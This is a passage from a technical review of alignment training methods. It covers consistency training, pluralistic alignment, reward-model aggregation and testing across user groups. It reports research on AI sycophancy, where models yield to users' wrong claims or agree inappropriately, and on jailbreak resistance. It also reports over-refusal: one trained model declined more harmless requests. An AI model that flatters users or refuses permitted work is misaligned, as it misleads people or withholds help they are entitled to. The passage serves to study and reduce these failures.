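Consistency training, a newer method, doesn't require an answer key. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used it to teach models to give the answer they would have given if the user had expressed no opinion. Their simpler version works as follows:

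1. The model answers a plain question, such as "What is 2 + 2?", with a list of options.
2. A program adds a sentence in which the user favours a wrong option.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model to give its original answer to the altered question.

A second version compares the model's internal activity instead of its words, and trains its activity on the altered question to resemble its activity on the plain one. The researchers compared both versions with DPO and with fine-tuning on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong answer.

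| Training | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 48.9% | 67.8% | 86.0% |
| Consistent answers | 61.7% | 79.5% | 89.2% |
| Consistent internal activity | 64.0% | 80.1% | 86.7% |
| DPO | 72.0% | 72.5% | 73.0% |
| Older model's answers | 61.8% | 73.0% | 81.4% |

Consistency training helped all three models, though Gemini had less room to improve. DPO worked best on the smallest model and made Gemini worse. Training on the older model's answers did the most damage to other abilities, cutting Gemini's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 90.3% to 66.4%. A developer who reuses an old anti-sycophancy dataset may therefore weaken a newer model, whereas consistency training generates new examples each time.

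But training a model to answer consistently doesn't correct its original answer. A model that wrongly answers that antibiotics cure colds would learn to give that answer whatever the user thinks. It might also learn to ignore too much of the prompt. When Irpan and colleagues used the method to make Gemini resist disguised harmful requests, the success rate of one set of attacks fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But on one test of harmless requests that resembled such attacks, the share Gemini answered also fell, from 98.1% to 73.1%.

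### Keeping the ability to change an answer

Irpan and colleagues tested sycophancy only with wrong suggestions, so their results don't show whether the trained models would still accept a correction. Other experiments suggest they might not. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and had a hesitant user suggest the right answer. Models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these suggestions.

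That is only partly a failure, because a hesitant suggestion without reasons is weak evidence, and a model that accepted every one would accept wrong ones too. Ma and colleagues provide a fairer test because their models received supporting evidence. They used DPO to train models to withstand pressure, update on evidence, or do both. The table shows one of the worst trade-offs, as percentage-point changes for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of fact-checking questions.

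| Training goal | Yielding to pressure | Updating on a reference note | Updating when the user states the same evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withstand pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Update on evidence | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
| Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |

Training the Llama model only against pressure made it less sycophantic but far worse at learning from evidence. Training it for both goals kept most of the reduction in sycophancy and avoided the damage to learning. But across four models and four sets of questions, joint training failed to improve both behaviours in seven of 16 cases. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since training the same Llama model only against pressure improved both behaviours on questions about lesser-known people and things.

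A developer should write several continuations of the same conversation. After the assistant says that antibiotics won't cure a cold, the user might repeat the claim more angrily, say that they are a nurse, or cite a study that doesn't exist. In these versions the assistant should explain its answer again, perhaps more clearly or kindly, without changing it. In others, the user might report a test that found a bacterial infection, or point out that the assistant has overlooked a symptom, and the assistant should reconsider.

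Some conversations should also begin with a mistake by the assistant. If the first answer is right in every example, the model can learn to defend its first answer regardless of the evidence. These conversations don't have to come from real users, but someone who knows the subject should check which of the user's replies justify changing the answer.

### Long conversations, other languages and cultures

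Success on single questions is weak evidence that a model will stay honest through a long conversation. In MedPRESS's scripted medical conversations, most failures appeared only after the user had pushed repeatedly. Wei and colleagues used sums and Irpan and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, neither of which involves repeated pressure. Anthropic's prefilled conversations come closer to real use.

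Telling an assistant about the user can also make it agree when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement, each written for an invented user. Adding a paragraph about that user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Adding a description of a different person made little difference.

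The researchers also placed a conversation of 32,000 tokens before the message. When it covered mathematics, science and programming, inappropriate agreement fell by 1.5 points. When it contained personal conversation, inappropriate agreement rose by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even if the conversation was someone else's. A developer who tests long conversations by adding neutral filler could therefore miss the problem. The conversations were fixed in advance, so the test did not measure the effect of a user who keeps arguing.

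Users' manner made a larger difference than any of this added material. Without a profile or earlier conversation, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages that signalled little openness to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of those that signalled a lot. Raters who all take correction well could easily miss this failure. A developer who knows about it can write closed-minded users into the training conversations, just as the researchers wrote them into their test.

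There is little direct evidence for other languages and cultures. Irpan and colleagues did not test whether consistency training carries over to another language, and Cheng and colleagues' participants were all fluent English speakers in the United States. Neuwinger and colleagues found that training on matched requests improved refusals even in languages missing from the training data. Something similar may happen with honesty, but declining a single request is easier than keeping to an answer through an argument.

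Translating the training conversations would be a sensible start, since the facts about antibiotics are the same in Hindi and English. The user's objections may need more work, because people differ in how openly they contradict an adviser, and a polite phrase that signals firm disagreement in one language may sound like acceptance in another. Fluent speakers can rewrite the user's side of the scripts as people around them would say it, including objections that appeal to a parent, a religious teacher or a local healer. The developer can then check whether the assistant still gives the right dose, and whether it does so without insulting the person whose advice it contradicts.

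## Training for value pluralism when ratings conflict

People who rate an assistant's advice to a woman deciding whether to take her widowed father into her home may disagree for good reasons. No fact settles that question, whereas an overdose is dangerous whatever the patient's family believes. The developer has to decide how the assistant should handle that disagreement. Training a reward model on the ratings doesn't avoid the decision, because the reward model still ranks one answer above the other.

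### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three goals that a developer could adopt:

- Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the ideas that a public finds acceptable. The assistant would give the woman the case for taking her father in and the case for a care home.
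- Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a stated perspective. If the woman says that her religion obliges her to look after her father, the assistant helps her to do so.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a particular population would. If 60% of people in her country would take the father in, the assistant recommends this in 60% of conversations.

Only distributional pluralism requires population data by definition, because the developer has no target until they choose a population and learn what its members think. For Overton pluralism, Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a substantial part of the population would agree with it. Experts can judge the evidence, but measuring agreement requires a poll. Steerable pluralism needs no survey if the perspective comes from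 a text, such as a church's published teaching. But if the model is meant to reflect the perspective of "rural parents", the developer needs evidence of what rural parents think.

Each goal also carries a different risk. If the developer sets the range of reasonable answers too wide, the assistant may present a fringe claim as one side of a debate. Stating how much support each view has would help. An assistant that adapts to a group can stereotype its members, and the developer must decide which perspectives the assistant should refuse to adopt. Under distributional pluralism, the assistant repeats harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. This approach also suits a researcher piloting a survey better than someone who asks for advice once and receives one opinion at random.

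The developer must also choose whose judgments define success. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* distinguishes between the whole population, a country or region, and a subgroup. An answer that covers the usual range of Swedish opinion about elderly parents might leave out a view that is common in India.

### What one reward model does with disagreement

Suppose answer A advises the woman to take her father in, and answer B advises a care home. Among the raters, 70% prefer A by 1 unit and 30% prefer B by 3 units, measured on the scale of Bradley-Terry scores. A rater in the larger group picks A with probability sigmoid(1), or 0.731. A rater in the smaller group picks A with probability sigmoid(−3), or 0.047. Then

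A's win rate = 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 0.526

A's fitted lead = log(0.526 / 0.474) = about 0.10

A's average benefit compared with B = 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2

The reward model scores A higher, although B gives more benefit on average. The result depends on how many raters come from each group.

| Raters who strongly prefer B | A's win rate | Higher score from the reward model | Higher average benefit |
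|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59.4% | A, by 0.38 | A, by 0.2 |
| 30% | 52.6% | A, by 0.10 | B, by 0.2 |
| 40% | 45.8% | B, by 0.17 | B, by 0.6 |

B has the higher average benefit once the second group exceeds 25% of raters, but the reward model doesn't score B higher until that group reaches about 34%. If the group makes up 40% of users but only 30% of raters, training favours the other answer even though B would benefit users more on average. Collecting more ratings from the same pool would make the developer more certain of this result without correcting it.

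A stronger preference in the smaller group wouldn't make B win. A rater who prefers B by 3 units already picks it 95% of the time, so a preference of 30 units adds little to its win rate. With 30% of raters in that group, A would still win just over 51% of comparisons however strongly they preferred B.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical case of this kind. A company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These wealthier customers would rather read about topics other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Most customers gain slightly, but the students who need the grant may not learn how they could afford college.

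Reinforcement learning can turn a small lead into a nearly uniform answer. If the starting model recommends A and B equally often, then under ideal training

probability of recommending A = sigmoid(k × A's fitted lead)

where k is larger when the developer lets the assistant drift further from the starting model. With a lead of 0.10, the assistant recommends A about three quarters of the time if k is 10 and more than 99% of the time if k is 50. The raters were almost evenly divided, but users would see only one side.

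### Borda count and the other candidates

With more than two answers, the ranking also depends on which other answers the raters saw. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average win rate against the other candidates. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO produces the same ordering.

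Suppose that raters compare three suggestions for the father: living with his daughter, a care home near her, and a care home far away. Of the raters, 60% rank them in that order. The other 40% put the nearby home first, the distant home second and living together last. If everyone chooses according to their ranking, the Borda counts are

living together = (60% + 60%) / 2 = 60%

nearby home = (40% + 100%) / 2 = 70%

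distant home = (40% + 0%) / 2 = 20%

The nearby home comes first, although 60% of raters would prefer that the father live with his daughter. Without the distant home, which is nobody's first choice, living together would win by 60% to 40%. Near-duplicates have a similar effect. If the model wrote a second version of the distant-home answer, the nearby home's count would rise to 80% and living together would stay at 60%.

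*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction that gives less weight to answers that are very similar to many others. The developer still has to decide how similar two answers must be for the correction to apply.

Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable answers. This can protect a minority from an answer it strongly dislikes, as it does here for the 40% who rank living together last. It can also favour a bland answer over a distinctive one that many people would love and others would hate. If a developer takes a majority vote on each pair before training, the training instead ranks answers by how many of these votes they win. Halpern and colleagues identify this as Copeland's rule, which would put living together first. The choice between raw ratings and majority votes can therefore determine what advice the assistant gives.

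Raters also have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% falsely ranked the nearby home last, its Borda count would fall to 40% and living together would win. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed a scheme of charges that makes honest rating each rater's best strategy, assuming that raters weigh the charges against their influence on the model. Paid contractors may have little motive to manipulate an assistant, but political activists might if they know their ratings will train it.

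### Getting more from each rater

If every rater preferred A by about 0.10, A would also win 52.6% of comparisons, but it would have the higher average benefit. With one anonymous comparison from each rater, the developer can't distinguish that population from the divided one. Shirali and colleagues conclude that no number of anonymous comparisons is enough to learn the average benefit.

A second judgment from each rater would help. If raters judged the same pair twice without remembering their first choice, they would pick the same answer both times about 70% of the time in the divided population, compared with 50% in the nearly indifferent one. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that two comparisons per rater can reveal the mix of preferences in a population, under certain assumptions about how those preferences vary. The time a rater takes to decide can also indicate how strong a preference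 is.

Raters could also give numerical scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to scores by ordinary least squares learns the average benefit if the scores measure benefit. But one person's 80 may be another's 60, and some of PRISM's raters gave very different scores to identical exchanges. Any calculation of average benefit has the same problem, because it treats one person's unit of benefit as equal to another's.

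The developer can also train a reward model to show when raters disagree. In distributional preference learning, the model estimates a range of possible scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on Anthropic data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The model detected the conflict without information about which instructions each rater had received. The developer can use a wide range to identify requests that call for several views or for more raters, but not to decide which answer to prefer.

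### Separate scores for separate groups

If raters fall into groups with different preferences, a developer can train a reward model for each. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, do this even when the groups aren't labelled in advance. Their algorithm assigns raters to whichever reward model best explains their choices, retrains the models and repeats. It then trains the assistant to raise the score of whichever group is worst off:

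goal = maximise the lowest group's (average score − penalty for drifting from the starting model)

In an experiment with film reviews by Chakraborty and colleagues, the larger group of simulated raters wanted positive text and the smaller group wanted concise text. Ordinary RLHF produced text that was positive but not concise. They proved that a single reward model must serve some groups worse than a model of their own would. The guaranteed minimum shortfall grows as a group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the raters shrinks.

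The care home example shows how this protection can lower the average benefit. Suppose each group scores the answer it likes less as 0, the majority scores A as 1, and the minority scores B as 3. If the assistant recommends A with probability p, the majority gets p on average and the minority gets 3 × (1 − p). Without the drift penalty, MaxMin-RLHF would choose p = 0.75, which makes the lower score as high as possible by giving both groups 0.75. Always recommending B would raise the average benefit to 0.9. If the minority made up only 3% of users, MaxMin-RLHF would still choose p = 0.75, although always recommending A would give an average benefit of 0.97.

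The choice of zero also matters. Adding 1 to both of the minority's scores wouldn't change its members' predicted choices, because those depend only on the difference between the scores. But MaxMin-RLHF would then always recommend A, since A would give both groups a score of 1. Shirali and colleagues prove that only weighted sums, such as the average across users, avoid this problem. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group therefore needs a way to compare how well off different groups are, which pairwise choices don't provide.

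Small groups are also a practical problem, because a reward model trained on few ratings is unreliable. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film review experiment with different group sizes. MaxMin-RLHF served both groups comparably well only when the minority made up at least about 20% of the raters.

Their remedy relies on the fact that groups often notice the same qualities in an answer but weigh them differently. The reward model has a shared layer that learns from everyone's ratings to detect a limited number of traits, and a small set of weights for each group. If the traits of a condolence include warmth, length and religious language, the shared layer detects the religious language, so religious raters' ratings only have to show how much they value it.

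Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and short dialogues, and it improved win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF. It helped most when the minority was small. The main version assumes that the developer knows each rater's group. It also assumes that a few shared traits can describe every group's preferences, so it may miss something that only the minority notices.

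### Personal reward models

A developer can also estimate each person's preferences separately. Park and colleagues propose a shared model of answers with a separate set of weights for each rater. For a new user, the developer can keep the shared model and fit only that user's weights. If individuals supply too few comparisons, the developer can group similar people, which makes the estimates more stable but less accurate for people who differ from the rest of their group.

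Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that assistants should normally be personalised, because the "average user" behind a single reward model may resemble nobody. Two programmers can reasonably want explanations of different lengths, and an assistant can satisfy both. She cites improvements of 15% to 30% from personalisation on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language models. Training and storing a model for each user is expensive, but an assistant can also learn preferences from earlier conversations or written instructions.

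Personalisation is a form of steerable pluralism, and it changes the stage at which the developer needs interaction data. The assistant can learn to follow preferences before release by practising on invented users. It can learn what a particular person wants only once that person tells it or uses it.

Gârbacea acknowledges that personalisation can confine people to views they already hold, keep serving preferences they have outgrown, and make manipulation easier. She proposes allowing it only within safety limits that apply to everyone. Those limits should include honesty, because models given a description of the user were more likely to agree with that user inappropriately. The woman's religion can affect which options the assistant explores with her, but not what it tells her about her father's medicines.

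### How much average benefit RLHF loses

Many developers will still want one assistant that serves users well on average. Distortion measures how far a training method falls short of that goal:

distortion = best possible average benefit / average benefit from the trained assistant

In the example where raters split 70% to 30%, always recommending B gives 0.9 and always recommending A gives 0.7. Choosing A therefore has a distortion of 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.29.

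Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad this ratio can get. They assume that each user's benefit from an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that users choose according to their own Bradley-Terry model. A number β describes how reliably they pick the better answer. If each user supplies one comparison, then even with unlimited users every training method has a worst-case distortion of at least

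(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

| β | How often a user picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest possible worst-case distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.66 |
| 5 | 99% | 2.53 |
| 10 | nearly always | 5.00 |

The worst case gets worse as users more reliably pick the answer they prefer. When people sometimes pick the answer they like less, how often they do so shows how small the difference is. If they always pick their favourite, a slight preference looks the same as a strong one.

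Gölz and colleagues found that a method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion. It trains the assistant to produce a mix of answers that no other mix would beat more than half the time. This guarantee covers the worst case, so the method doesn't necessarily improve every case. In the care home example with two answers, it would still choose A, because A wins 52.6% of comparisons.

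RLHF does worse. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, its worst-case distortion is at least about β for large β, which is twice the unavoidable amount. When the assistant has to stay close to the starting model, as in normal training, the worst case can grow exponentially with β. If the two answers in each pair aren't independent, distortion can be arbitrarily large even for a fixed β.

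Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The reply traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and those that the starting model tends to write. For a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores, the worst-case distortion in a typical case is roughly proportional to β × B, where B is a limit on the logarithm of the mismatch. If some kind of answer is ten times as common in the comparisons as in the model's own writing, B is at least 2.3. For a hundredfold difference, it is at least 4.6. When the two sources match, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible result.

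In both papers, comparisons alone leave some unavoidable loss. The 2025 result covers the worst combination of users, comparisons and starting model, while the reply shows that a developer can avoid much of the danger by choosing the comparisons well. Both are mathematical results about average benefit, and a minority can still be badly served when the average is high.

The reply also implies a drawback to offering raters more varied answers. If a model almost never writes a religious condolence, adding one to the comparisons increases the mismatch between the answers being compared and those the model usually writes. Comparing only its usual answers would remove the mismatch but teach the model nothing about religious comfort. A developer could first fine-tune the model on varied condolences, so that it produces both kinds, and then collect comparisons. Neither paper tested this sequence,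 but it follows from the reply's explanation of the loss.

An assistant that can give different answers to different groups can do better still. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that limits distortion for every named group at once, even when a person belongs to several. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring benefit with other ratings. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

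Preferences among four coffees are much simpler than preferences about advice on a parent. The method also needs each user's group memberships in both training and use. Giving a group that makes up 1% of users the same guarantee as one that makes up 10% takes ten times as many comparisons in total. But adding more groups of similar size raises the total only slightly, so a developer doesn't need a separate dataset for every combination of age, religion and country.

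### When a model acquires its values

Better ways of combining preferences may have little effect if the model's opinions have already settled. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the opinions of Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters as they were trained to be assistants. The researchers drew 550 questions from PRISM on 11 topics, including abortion and immigration. At intervals during training, each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers supported the topic, opposed it or were neutral.

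Most of the change came early, when the models were learning from example answers. Fine-tuning the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first 9% of training steps. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset of tasks, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 1 point and the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 15 points.

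Bhatia and colleagues think the neutrality probably came from GPT-3.5, which wrote many of WildChat's answers and tended to avoid taking sides. A developer who fine-tunes on real conversations can therefore collect requests from a varied population and still teach the assistant the values of whichever model answered them.

The researchers then trained models on UltraFeedback with three preference-learning methods. On abortion, immigration and climate change, most shifts were 13 points or less, but one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. The better and worse answers in standard datasets usually express similar values, so training on them does little to change a model's opinions. When the researchers built pairs of answers that expressed clearly different values, preference training could change the models' opinions, and the result depended on the method.

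A developer who wants an assistant to present several views should therefore include them in the example answers from the start. Preference data can adjust the result later if the candidate answers differ in the values they express. The experiment didn't include larger models or many rounds of training, so it doesn't show how strongly a leading assistant's early values persist.

### Learning from existing surveys

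Pollsters have asked millions of people about contested questions, and developers can train on the results. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called SubPOP from American surveys in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*. Its training set has 3,229 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center, with the share of each group that chose each option. Given a question and a group, such as people living in the South, the model learns to assign each option a probability that matches the share of the group that chose it.

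The researchers tested the models on other Pew questions and on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. They measured how far the predicted shares would have to move along the response scale to match the real ones, so lower numbers are better. The table shows the results for Llama 3 70B.

| Prediction | Other Pew questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
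| Original model, best simple prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Model trained on surveys | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Another sample of real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The original model closed about 27% of the gap between equal shares and real respondents. Training raised this to 57% on the Pew questions and 64% on the General Social Survey. The model also improved on groups missing from the training data, so surveys can teach a model something general about how opinions vary. Its errors were still about three times as large as the differences between two samples of people.

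Training on surveys has so far worked better for predicting opinions than for changing how an assistant behaves. SubPOP covers only Americans and multiple-choice questions, and the tests included no requests for advice. Agarwal and colleagues trained national assistants on a values survey, but the assistants kept little of the variation between countries.

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) used a broader mix of existing data from more than 40 sources, including opinion surveys, people's ratings of chatbots, collections of poems and random numbers. Each training example describes a task and then shows several outputs in random order. Before the first output, the model can only spread its probability over everything the description allows. As it sees more outputs, it can adjust its predictions to the particular person or source.

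Ordinary assistant training often weakened this ability. In 76 comparisons between pretrained models and their assistant versions, the assistants were significantly less accurate in 35 and more accurate in seven. Spectrum Tuning starts from the pretrained model instead. On multiple-choice tasks from sources it hadn't seen, it gave better probabilities than the pretrained model in 14 of 15 comparisons. But its most likely answer was more accurate in only three comparisons and less accurate in two.

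Pretrained models may therefore already represent much of the variety that a developer wants, and existing data can help preserve it. But Spectrum Tuning trains models to match a range of outputs, so a developer would still have to combine it with training for helpful conversation, refusals and honesty.

A model can learn Overton pluralism, which means putting several views in one answer. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, used one model to combine the outputs of several others trained on text from different communities. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small model to give several views by itself. Survey data could help the model choose which views to include and tell the user how common each one is, which would reduce the risk of false balance.

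How far existing data can replace new raters depends on which kind of pluralism the developer wants. For distributional pluralism, a recent survey of the right population is better than a new group of preference raters because it directly measures the distribution of answers the model should match. Such a survey may not help with open-ended requests. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* notes that for many of these, nobody knows how often people would give each answer. Standard polls don't cover requests such as how to comfort a bereaved stranger, and some populations an assistant serves have few good surveys.

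Surveys also record what people think, which may differ from what they want an assistant to say, as the public's constitution for Anthropic suggested. Without collecting any conversations, a developer can ask a few hundred people whether they want the assistant to give an opinion, give a balanced account or help them within their own beliefs.

Even with a good survey, people who hold each view should check the assistant's answers. Someone who took in a parent out of duty may notice that the assistant describes doing so only as a sacrifice.

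## Testing across user groups before and after release

An assistant can pass a random test and still fail a small group of its users. Suppose that a group makes up 2% of users, and that in 5% of conversations with them the assistant gives in to a false claim about medicine because it misreads how they object. If everyone holds the same number of conversations and nobody else meets this failure, it appears in 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 of all conversations, or 1 in 1,000. The chance that a test misses it completely is

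(1 − failure rate)^(number of conversations)

Suppose a failure occurs in 0.1% of all conversations but in 5% of conversations with one user group. A random sample of 500 conversations has about a 61% chance of missing the failure, because 0.999^500 is about 0.61. Sampling 60 conversations with that group has about a 95% chance of finding it, because 0.95^60 is about 0.05. Random sampling would need about 3,000 conversations to reach the same chance. However, testers can only target the group if they already know which one to sample.

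### Sampling each group on purpose

A developer can organise the testing as follows:

1. List the groups and situations to expect, including languages, ages, subjects, and users who are upset or push back.
2. Collect enough conversations from each to reveal the failures that matter.
3. Report the failure rate for each group as well as overall.
4. Release the assistant in stages, and stop if any group's failure rate passes a limit chosen beforehand.
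5. Sample real conversations after release, and add newly discovered problems to the list.

The list should include some combinations of traits. Claude 3 Opus refused far more questions from users described as both foreign and less educated, but not from users with only one of these traits.

Some groups also need their own standard of good behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes separate tests for users under 18, for whom the company sets stricter rules on subjects such as eating disorders, dangerous challenges and emotional reliance. Astra did better than its predecessor in all six test categories. The tests use deliberately difficult cases, so they don't show how often teenagers encounter failures.

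Finding a failure takes fewer conversations than measuring how often it happens. In 60 conversations with the group above, the developer should expect about three failures, but that result would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from 1% to 14%. With 400 conversations, the margin of error is about two percentage points. As with ratings, the conversations should come from many different people.

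Deliberate sampling distorts the overall result unless the developer weights each group's failure rate by its share of real conversations. Suppose the developer tests 200 conversations from the small group and 200 from everyone else, and finds failure rates of 5% and 1%. Pooling them gives 3%, but the weighted rate is 0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.1%. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If 20 groups have identical failure rates, at least one has a 64% chance of looking different at the usual 5% significance level. The developer should therefore check any surprising result by repeating the test with new conversations.

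Simulated users are a poor substitute for real people when testing across user groups. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared them with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail customer-service tasks. Agents succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, and the gap widened with age. The simulated users were least accurate at representing speakers of African American and Indian English, so a developer who relied on them would get the worst information about some of the people most likely to have trouble.

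### Which groups rank assistants differently

HUMAINE, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), tested how preferences between assistants vary across groups. Prolific, the company whose marketplace supplied PRISM's participants, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 models. It recruited from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation, and collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons for each group. One person could belong to several groups.

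Participants chose their own topic and sent each message to two anonymous models at once, for at least three turns. They then picked a winner or declared a tie on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, trust and safety, and overall quality. This produced 119,890 judgments.

The researchers analysed them with an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula that allows for ties and for differences between groups. Each model has an overall skill, plus an adjustment for the participant's age group, ethnicity and politics. For a given participant, A's advantage over B is

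η = (A's skill − B's skill) + (sum of A's adjustments − sum of B's adjustments) / √3

and the probabilities of the three outcomes are

P(A wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(B wins) = e^(−η) / Z

where ν reflects how readily people declare a tie, and Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two models have equal skill, but A's adjustment for people over 55 is 0.7 higher than B's. Then η is about 0.4. If ν is 0.22, people over 55 would choose A 63% of the time, choose B 28% of the time and declare a tie 9% of the time.

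The fitting method pulls adjustments towards zero unless the data support them, so a few unusual votes don't create a large apparent difference. The researchers averaged each model's adjustments using census weights to estimate the ranking for the whole population.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

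Some of this movement is probably chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But chance affects the ethnic and political rankings too, so it's unlikely to explain why age mattered about twice as much. The result differs from the DICES safety ratings, where Black and white raters disagreed sharply about the lynching conversation. The groups that disagree most about which model they prefer may therefore not be the ones that disagree most about harm.

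HUMAINE's statistical model adds up the effects of age, ethnicity and politics, so it can miss preferences specific to a combination of these traits. When Petrova and colleagues examined how often people declared ties, such combinations accounted for 7% to 50% of the variation between groups, depending on the country and the pair of traits. The largest British effects are uncertain because some combinations were rare, with only 26 observations from Black supporters of the Reform UK party, for example.

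The test also provides little information about refusals or honesty. Participants declared a tie on trust and safety 65% of the time, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner, probably because chats about sport or cooking seldom raise safety issues. Petrova and colleagues recommend specialised scenarios for testing such qualities. A developer can write these in matched versions, as RefusalBench does for protein research, and have people from each group take part.

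### Testing whether a reward model has one fixed taste

Developers can look for some of these problems earlier, in the reward model. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models change their ranking of answers when a user wants something different. Its 1,097 items cover chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each item, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, length, technical detail, objectivity and structure. For each answer, a model then wrote a request that the answer would fit better than the other three, along with two paraphrases of that request.

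One item concerns the meaning of "armed robbery". A short, formal answer suits someone who wants a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one suits someone explaining the term to teenagers at a safety workshop. Each of the four answers is the right one equally often, so a reward model that always ranked them in the same order would choose correctly in exactly half of the pairs and pick the best answer a quarter of the time.

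The researchers tested 24 reward models, including general language models used as graders. The table shows the two best and a model trained with DPO, whose probabilities can serve as scores.

| Model | Better of two | Best of four | Same ranking for all three phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed ranking | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Tülu 3 8B, trained with DPO | 55.4% | 31.1% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3 235B, asked to rank all four | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
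| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |

Even the best reward models picked the wrong answer about half the time when choosing among four. Qwen, by far the largest model in the table, also changed its ranking for most items when the same request was reworded. A developer who trained an assistant on these scores could push it towards one style even for users who had asked for another.

These preferences were fairly easy to detect because each request described what the user wanted, which real users often don't do. The test covers style in English, not religion or culture, and models wrote both the requests and the answers. Zhou and Li also didn't train assistants with the reward models, so it is unclear how much a better score would help users.

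### Replaying real conversations

A test with prepared requests reveals only failures that somebody thought to look for. Developers with an existing product can also see how a new model responds to what people actually ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. A program samples users' messages at random from recent conversations and keeps each conversation up to that point.
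2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. Other models search these replies for new kinds of failure and count the known kinds.
4. After release, the developer repeats the count on real conversations and checks the forecast.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Software first removed identifying details. The researchers excluded temporary chats, business accounts, employees' conversations and anything with an attached file.

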